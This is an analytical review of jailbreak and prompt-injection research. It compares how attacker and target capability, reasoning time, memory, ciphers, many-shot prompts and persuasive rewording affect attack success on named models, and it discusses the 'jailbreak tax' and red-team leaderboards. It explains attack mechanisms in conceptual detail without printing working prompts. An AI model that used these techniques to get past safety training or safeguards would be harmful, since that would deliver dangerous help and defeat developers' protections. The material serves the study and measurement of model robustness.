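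Panfilov's capability gap is also a difference between two quantities, so it has some of the same weakness, though less seriously because the study reports the trends for attackers and targets separately. When the target stays fixed, only the attacker's capability changes, so the effect of attacker capability is fairly clear. The effect of target capability is less certain because more capable targets tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, and removing the attackers' refusals does not correct for that.

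### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four attacker models that reason in hidden text before they reply. Each attacker received written instructions, including suggested persuasion techniques, and held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful goals, without human intervention. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, which meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a jailbreak.

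The study's best-known figure is a success rate of 97.14%. This doesn't mean that a typical attacker broke a typical target 97% of the time. It means that on 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply. If every pair had an independent 10% chance on every goal, the pooled rate would be

1 − 0.9^36 ≈ 98%.

The differences between models are more informative, although these figures are also pooled. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of goals, against GPT-4o on 61%, against Llama 3.1 70B on 33% and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

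Two results do not fit a simple rule based on attacker size. Qwen3 235B did badly as an attacker despite its size. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Grok 3 Mini, the small version of Grok 3, was nearly as successful as DeepSeek-R1.

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before replying. On a random subset of the goals, 4 of the 900 replies it obtained from the targets received the top score. The average harm score was 1.845 for R1 and 0.885 for V3. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so this nearly compares two attackers of equal size.

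Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. The comparison between R1 and V3 supports this, but Qwen3 235B also reasons, and its average harm score was only 0.55, lower than V3's, evidently because it could not keep to its task.

In all three studies, changing the attacker could greatly change a target's measured robustness, so a success rate means little without the attacker's name. The attacker's own safety training also mattered in all three. Panfilov and colleagues removed it, Nathanson and colleagues measured its effect, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw DeepSeek-R1 withdraw from conversations after obtaining a harmful answer.

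The evidence that capability protects a target is weaker. In Hagendorff's study, Llama 3.1 70B was much harder to break than Gemini 2.5 Flash (33% compared with 71%), although it is older and less capable. Safety training seems more likely than capability to explain the difference.

### The forecast about human red-teaming

Panfilov and colleagues infer from their curve that attackers of fixed capability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. If targets keep improving and human red-teamers do not, the gap becomes more negative and the predicted success rate approaches zero.

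The newest relevant data come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, so the results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used 16 copies of an attacker model, which worked in pairs and shared notes on what they had tried. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. In one of the 100 scenarios, the agent books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record someone's blood pressure.

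The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded within 150 queries. The attackers could not see the target's reasoning, and the researchers switched off the safeguards around the Gemini models.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
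| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon fits the forecast well, since Argon itself was the only attacker to succeed against it and the three weaker ones never did. Kurakin and colleagues also report that human red-teaming may be nearing its limit. Fewer than 1% of the human-written injections reused from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, a person who could adapt those attacks to the new model might do better.

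Other parts of the table fit less well. If the gap alone determined success, every model would succeed about equally often against a copy of itself, at a rate that Panfilov's curve puts at 31%. In the table, the rate is 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Even the weakest attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models that score highly on general tests of capability. An attacker that never became more capable would still have plenty of targets if some developers released capable models with little resistance to attack.

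Panfilov's curve describes a typical target and cannot show this kind of variation, because it is a median and leaves out the outliers. Anyone making a forecast about a particular future model also has to consider how its developer trained it.

#### What one benchmark can measure

The forecast also depends on placing people on the same scale as models, which is difficult. Few people could answer exam questions in law, physics and psychology as well as a current model can, yet a person with a poor overall score might be very good at persuasion. The correlation with social science scores suggests that the total score is partly a proxy for some narrower skill.

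Small errors in the benchmark also have large effects on the prediction near the top of the scale, so a few faulty questions could noticeably change a forecast about the strongest models. According to the curve, an attacker that scores 0.50 succeeds on 31% of goals against a target with the same score and 24% against a target that scores 0.55. For an attacker that scores 0.90, success falls from 31% against a target with the same score to 11% against one that scores 0.95.

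Kurakin and colleagues compared their attackers by a different measure, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on it and was also by far the best of five attackers when the target was Argon itself. GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, but each succeeded in about 3% of scenarios. Five models are too few to show which benchmark best predicts attack success.

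#### Attacks that need little capability

PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo all depend on a language model that can write a convincing prompt, so a more capable attacker has an advantage. Other attacks need much less. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, uses no attacker model, yet with enough attempts it achieved most goals on GPT-4o, which no capability score would have predicted.

Training can also make up for an attacker's lack of general capability. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers that another team trained by reinforcement learning to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Some had only about a billion parameters and would be expected to do poorly based on either size ratio or capability gap, but they could still jailbreak much larger models.

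Simple attacks still work on recent models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, a kind of persuasive rewording that a person can do.

Success also depends on the number of attempts. Panfilov's tests stopped at 25 attempts per goal. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. A short test can therefore underestimate how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

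#### Attackers who learn

The forecast is weakest where it treats an attacker's capability as fixed, because attackers can reuse what worked before. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with a shared store of attack strategies, using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. With the store kept empty, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded as the attacker in 9% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 65%. When the system could add a new strategy after a success, both rates rose by 30 percentage points, to 39% and 95%, even though the models, and so the capability gap, had not changed.

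A store of lessons prepared in advance on an older Gemini target and then frozen helped the weaker attacker, which reached 27%, but made almost no difference to Argon, which reached 66%. Lessons from the current target were evidently more useful than those from an earlier one.

Memory can also help an attacker within a single conversation. The attack in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deletes an unproductive exchange from the target's conversation and keeps a short note for the attacker on what it tried and why that failed. With the smaller of two Mistral models as the attacker, it succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o in up to five runs. The best of three older methods, using the larger Mistral model, succeeded on 15.6%.

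In two tests by Novikova and colleagues, the larger attacker's success rate averaged 51.1% with the full method and 36.1% when it kept no memory of its failed attempts. The smaller attacker, with memory intact, averaged 35.0% in the same tests. Removing the memory therefore lowered success about as much as using the smaller model. This suggests that memory and capacity both matter, although Novikova and colleagues conclude that memory matters more.

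Human red-teamers also learn from failures and share what they find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared jailbreaks assembled by experts with jailbreaks assembled by random search from the same components. The experts' jailbreaks had a higher average success rate on every model, largely because experts concentrated on a few effective components. But the gains were usually largest where safeguards were already weak. On the two most vulnerable models, the experts mostly did better in areas where random search had already succeeded, rather than finding a different kind of weakness. Expertise therefore still helped in 2026, at least compared with random search, which is a much weaker baseline than a capable attacker model.

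People can also use attacker models. A red-teamer who directs a swarm of Gemini 4 Argon agents can draw on at least Argon's capability, and on more as new models come out. The forecast seems most plausible for a person who works alone, writes every prompt by hand and has only a few attempts. For people with access to strong models, the relevant gap is between the best attacker they can obtain and the target. Developers can widen that gap for a while by keeping their strongest models private, but it narrows again when others release attackers of similar capability.

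## Experiments on how a target's abilities help or hinder an attack

Some attacks depend on the target's own abilities. A model that can decode a disguised request can answer it, but it can also recognise the request's purpose. The capability gap doesn't capture this because it uses one score for all the target's abilities and assumes that a higher score means more protection. Experiments on particular skills give some idea of when an ability helps the attacker and when it helps the defence.

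### Why safety training fails on some prompts

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that much of the later literature has adopted.

They call the first one competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to produce likely text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. One of their attacks told the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction itself is harmless, but a refusal is very unlikely after such an opening. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4. When the required opening was a neutral greeting, the success rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for unaltered requests. This fits the later finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

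The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires skills that its safety training did not cover. For example, GPT-4 could read requests written in a standard computer encoding, but its safety training probably included few examples of refusing such requests.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including the unaltered request as a control, on 32 harmful requests and labelled every reply by hand. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% of the time on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. But 91% of GPT-3.5's replies to them were neither harmful answers nor refusals. The model also failed on a harmless request in the same encoding, so it seemed safer only because it could not read the encoding. The best-known role-play prompt succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 (97%) than on GPT-4 (75%). For each model,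 at least one attack worked on every request, so GPT-4 was vulnerable on as many requests as GPT-3.5, though to different attacks.

Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up a model will not by itself fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, whatever its size. For instance, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning objective also penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. Mismatched generalisation could get worse with scale, because a larger model learns more skills and safety training has to cover them all. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot detect harmful content in a message it cannot decode.

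The argument is plausible, but Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of any of these models and had to infer the causes by observing which attacks worked. The argument also covers only scale, and a developer who scales up a model can extend its safety training too.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also predicts from mismatched generalisation that tricks a model resists one at a time may work in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Wei's strongest combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, far more than any of its simple components. But combining tricks does not always help against a stronger model. Three of ObscurePrompt's four instructions worked better on Llama 3 70B than on the 8B model, yet all four together worked much worse.

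### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the unwanted answers on a test of malevolent personality traits.

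The effect followed a power law in the number of examples n,

average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K,

where C reflects how reluctant the model is at the start, α is how fast it learns from the examples, and K is a floor that can be zero. Suppose that C is 8 and K is 0 for two models, and that α is 0.25 for one and 0.5 for the other. With one example, both have a typical probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%, of giving the harmful reply. With 256 examples, the probability is 14% for the slower learner and 61% for the faster one.

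Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones tended to have a higher α and so needed fewer examples. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the study for general readers, this is probably because larger models are better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of power law.

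Ordinary safety training raised C but did not lower α, so the attacker needed more examples but could still succeed. By the formula, doubling C multiplies the required number of examples by 2^(1/α), which is 16 for the slower learner above and 4 for the faster one. The same safety training would therefore protect the faster learner less. Changing the prompt before it reached the model was more effective, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

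*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, but later results cast doubt on in-context learning as the explanation. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered most. Repeated examples and even random filler text could get past safety training. If length alone weakens refusals, in-context learning is only part of the cause, and a model that learns better from examples need not be easier to attack.

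The attack was also much less successful against the first reasoning models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried it on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, and it succeeded on fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The success rate reached 25% when they reworded the requests as questions about the past, but it was often unclear whether those answers broke any rule. The Claude 2.0 result is therefore good evidence that a useful skill can create a weakness, but it is a poor guide to how vulnerable large models are today.

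### Learning an invented code

An attack with a known cipher works only if the target has already learned that cipher. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) removed this limit by teaching the target a new code inside the prompt. Their query-only algorithm generates a random code, gives the model translation examples, sends the harmful request in code and decodes the reply. If an attempt fails, it generates another code. The attacker can adjust the difficulty of the code by changing how many letters it replaces.

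For the two smaller models examined most closely, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded most often when the code was of medium difficulty. The models understood and refused requests in very easy code, and they produced nonsense when the code was very hard.

Huang, Li and Tang conclude that the attack gets stronger as models become more capable. Their best evidence is a test with 35 goals and six attempts per goal, in which the more capable model of a family reached the higher peak success rate. The main results are less tidy:

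| Target | Attempts per goal | Success on 320 HarmBench goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% |

GPT-4o was slightly harder to break than its smaller version, even with four more attempts per goal. The attack needs a target with some minimum level of skill, but above that level its success rate does not rise steadily with capability in these figures.

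The researchers also doubt that the main cause is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training never covered coded text. They suggest that the model has to translate, answer and check for harm at the same time, and that translating leaves too little capacity for the check. If so, a code should stop working once a model can translate it easily, whereas under mismatched generalisation it should keep working until a developer adds coded examples to the safety training. If overload is the cause, an attacker could still switch to a harder code, and the study found codes that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not learn.

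The same study tested Wei's proposal that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. When a second and third copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the input and output for harm, the success rate fell by only about 10 percentage points, from 73.8%. Filters as capable as the target did not stop most of the attacks in this case, but they were general-purpose models instructed to act as filters, not models trained for the job.

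### Understanding persuasion

Zeng and colleagues suggested that stronger models may be easier to persuade. The one-goal gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave this idea little support, but their tests of defences fit it somewhat better. One defence rephrased each persuasive prompt before the target saw it, and another split the prompt's words into unusual tokens. Rephrasing cut the success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 94% to 58% on GPT-3.5 and from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. With unusual tokens, success fell to 24%, 62% and 76% respectively. The stronger models could probably still follow the altered arguments.

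The gap between Llama and the GPT models is large, but with only 50 goals, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues also limit the suggestion to model families on which persuasion works. It did not work on Claude, and they suspect a difference in training was responsible.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that each model it tested was susceptible to a different mix of persuasive principles, so a ranking of models by how easily they are persuaded may depend on which techniques the tester uses. Persuasive rewording still works on some models released in 2026, so greater capability has not removed the weakness.

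### Longer reasoning as a defence

Zaremba and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model's abilities can help it resist attacks. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering and changed nothing else about the models. This separates the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and safety training, which comparisons between different models cannot do.

Most of their tests used unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker controlled and used to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the right answer. More text or more attempts helped the attacker, but for any fixed amount of either, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. In one transcript, the model's reasoning identified the passage as an attempt to make it answer 42, then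 as the part it had to ignore, and the model did the multiplication.

The effect was smaller with human attackers and real content rules. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with no clear trend across the three levels between. Prompts that had worked at one level were also less likely to work at higher levels. Of the prompts found at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

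Zaremba and colleagues also found several cases in which more reasoning did not help:

- **Ambiguous requests.** An automated attacker that rewrote harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and the resulting question was often one that the model's rules allowed. The researchers blame the mismatch between those rules and the judge's. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but it cannot settle what an unclear rule forbids.
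- **Very short reasoning.** When the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, success first rose with reasoning time and then fell. With almost no reasoning, the model could not carry out the attacker's instructions either.
- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** A prompt that got the model to think less made other attacks more effective, especially on o1-mini.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At all but the lowest setting, the replies with the longest reasoning were more likely than typical replies to be successful attacks. In these cases the model seemed to be stuck in a loop.

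The rise and fall in the second case is what one would expect if a target needs some ability for the attack to work and more to resist it. The same mechanism may also explain why the encoded requests of 2023 worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5, although nobody has shown that it does.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that the benefit extends beyond OpenAI's models to smaller open ones, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But if attackers can access the reasoning steps, longer reasoning makes a model less robust because it gives them more to exploit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. If that is right, models still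 need good safety training for reasoning to build on.

### How useful a jailbroken answer is

The studies so far mostly count how often a model gives in. An attacker also needs the answer to be right, and a jailbreak can make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they used maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, by instruction, by fine-tuning or by rewording the questions to sound dangerous. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

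(B − J) / B,

where B is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Refusals do not count towards J, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the success rate.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks. On school maths problems, PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by up to 91%, which would take it from 93.9% to about 8%, while many-shot prompts reduced it very little. An attack's success rate did not indicate how large its tax would be. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

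Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the tax falls as models get larger. For most attacks, it was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion and 70-billion versions.

#### A smaller tax on stronger models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five biology benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Averaged over jailbreaks and benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

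These are relative losses, like the jailbreak tax. The absolute loss, the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls, averaged 20.4 for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as the last row of the table shows.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 accuracy | Haiku 4.5 loss | Opus 4.6 accuracy | Opus 4.6 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 25.5 points (39%) | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.1 points (6%) |
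| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 27.1 points (33%) | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.1 points (2%) |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 15.2 points (32%) | 71.9% → 67.4% | 4.5 points (6%) |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 16.2 points (30%) | 66.7% → 66.7% | none |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 17.9 points (31%) | 97.0% → 73.2% | 23.8 points (25%) |

On CloningScenarios, Opus lost more points than Haiku but a smaller share of its accuracy, because it started much higher. The attacker gets the accuracy that remains, which was far higher for Opus on every benchmark.

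The table probably understates the damage to the weaker model because the questions are multiple choice. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Haiku loses 64% of its above-chance score on GPQA, and Opus loses 8%.

Much of the difference comes from decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, and in a sample of transcripts, accuracy was closely related to whether the model had decoded the question. Decoding may also explain the conflict with Nikolić and colleagues. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in their study, PAIR and TAP, use another model to rewrite the prompt around the question. A stronger target can recover a question from a cipher, but it may not be able to recover one that the rewriting has confused or distorted. The two studies also compared models within different families, Llama 3.1 in one and Claude in the other, and only Zhu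 and colleagues searched for the best way to ask.

When jailbroken, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 11.4% of its accuracy without extended thinking and 7.7% at maximum thinking. More reasoning time therefore makes a jailbroken Opus 4.6 more useful to an attacker, although it made o1-preview harder to jailbreak.

The tax persists for some kinds of work. Across all models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks with tools, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this setting, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

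Zhu and colleagues measured the tax for all 28 jailbreaks, though most could not get past Anthropic's current safeguards. They therefore measured the value of a successful jailbreak, not how often one succeeds.

#### Fewer successes but more help

Suppose an attacker asks each of two models 100 questions. The smaller model answers 50 and the larger one answers 30. These success rates are invented, but the accuracies below are those of jailbroken Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond. We assume that these accuracies also hold for the questions each model answers.

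| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy after the jailbreak | 39.1% | 87.3% |
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 20 | 26 |

The larger model is clearly safer by attack success rate, but the attacker gets about a third more correct answers from it. It would give fewer correct answers than the smaller model only if it answered fewer than 23 of the 100 questions.

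The difference grows when a task has several steps. Suppose each of the 100 requests is a task with three steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. The smaller model completes about 3 tasks (50 × 0.391³), and the larger one completes about 20 (30 × 0.873³). The larger model would help the attacker less than the smaller one on such tasks only if its attack success rate were below about 4.5%.

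## Tests of frontier models as deployed

Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot usually faces the trained model, classifiers that check the prompt, the answer or both, and account rules that let the developer suspend a customer who keeps trying. In 2025 and 2026, outside testers attacked these systems mostly through the interfaces that customers use. Their results are good evidence of how hard current products are to break, but much weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because most of the developers keep their models' sizes secret.

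### Three Claude models and 7,826 goals

The most detailed of these studies is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). Franco tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in the first version, which appeared in June 2026, and added the newer Fable 5.1 in a later revision.

The test list has 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An open model without refusals wrote the attack prompts, and a fast scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then evaluated every flagged reply, and Franco counted a reply as a success only if at least four judged it harmful.

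The tests used both TAP (the tree search) and PAP (persuasive rewording) against all three models on every goal. TAP ran for three rounds, with three revisions of each prompt and four prompts kept per round, so it could send about 24 queries per goal, compared with about 340 in the original paper.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
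| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The study's text at one point calls PAP the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but the counts put TAP slightly ahead.

The tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also included six kinds of static obfuscation. These are fixed changes to a request, such as ciphers and role-play framings, that do not adapt to the target's replies. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Encoded requests worked far more often on GPT-4 in 2023.

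Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. Their combined rates differed by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 3.5.

The result for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for both attacks, whereas the rate rose far more for PAP than for TAP. That assumption is doubtful because, in this study, PAP gave the attacker model one chance to write a persuasive message, while TAP let it retry after a failure. Better writing could easily matter more for PAP. Franco also points out that a stronger attacker should not make a target safer, yet TAP's success on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that the target changed, but it does not show how much of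 the rise elsewhere came from the attacker.

The scorer that guided TAP also changed, which could account for much of the difference under that attack. The judges confirmed 59.9% of the successes that the scorer reported on Fable 5 and 93.8% of those on Fable 5.1. About 260 searches on Fable 5 therefore stopped early at a reply that the judges later rejected. If all 260 had continued and found a real success, TAP's rate on Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, close to the 8.75% on Fable 5.1. Most of them would probably have failed, but the true gap may well be smaller than the table shows. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker and scorer would answer the question, but Franco has not done that.

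Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate at every voting threshold. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes are required for a success. If one or two out of five are enough, Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1.

The models also had different weak areas. On cybersecurity goals, the combined success rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, so a list with many more cybersecurity goals could have put Opus 4.8 last. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

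### Empty replies

Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes from attempts that got no reply. When Franco excluded those attempts, TAP's success rates on the three models ranged only from 9.7% to 12.1%, but the large differences under PAP remained. Franco concludes that tree search breaks all three models at similar rates once they answer, and that the real difference between them is how well they resist persuasion.

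The three rates are hard to compare because each covers only the prompts that the model answered, and those prompts differ between models. The prompts that Fable 5 didn't answer may have been mostly the most dangerous ones, so we can't infer from its 9.7% rate how it would have done on the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered.

The cause of the empty replies is also unclear. Franco treats them as the model declining to engage, but a model that refuses normally writes a sentence or two, and a classifier that blocks an answer could leave the reply empty. The study did not model the filters and monitoring of a finished product, but Anthropic may run classifiers on the interface that Franco used. If classifiers caused most of the empty replies, the success rate over all attempts measures the safeguard system, while the rate over answered attempts is closer to measuring the model. Research on model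 size would then need the rate over answered attempts, although an attacker would care about the rate over all attempts.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, looked for what it calls universal jailbreaks, because a method that works repeatedly is more useful to an attacker than one harmful answer. The first edition of its *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

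FAR.AI tested 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations of 67 building blocks, which came largely from public sources. Each combination was first tried on eight goals per area. Those that succeeded on at least half of an area's goals were tried on 24, and those that succeeded on half of the 24 were tried on the full 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
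|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's toolkit would spend on average. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this cost as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not a price anyone would pay on a market.

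The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If 0.3% of all random combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so the true share for these models could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The share for Grok 4.5 was 6.3%, or 21 times as high, but the prices differ by a factor of more than 240. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the cost of each attempt, which would depend on what the developer charges and how much the model writes. The counts are therefore a better guide to robustness than the prices.

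The 75% threshold is also stricter than it appears. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the automated evaluators had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology, the evaluators missed about a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The expert combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but some may still have worked on most of the biology goals on Grok 4.5 and fallen short of the threshold.

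FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 is compatible with Franco's count of 620 successes on that model, which covered all the attacks. FAR.AI used only static attacks, and these almost never worked on Fable 5 in Franco's tests either. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they were too expensive to run at this scale, although it expects them to do better against the most robust models. FAR.AI also tested only severe threats, and developers have put most of their effort into two of these, biological weapons and hacking.

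*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's team had broken every model it had tested, but that the time needed varied widely. On a single model, the team took about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Size cannot explain this thirtyfold difference, because the model was the same. Between two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Davies credits such gains to companies' investment in classifiers and additional training, but admits that working time is a rough measure. The team broke the earlier of the two models with a public attack it already knew, so the improvement looks larger than it would if both searches had started from nothing.

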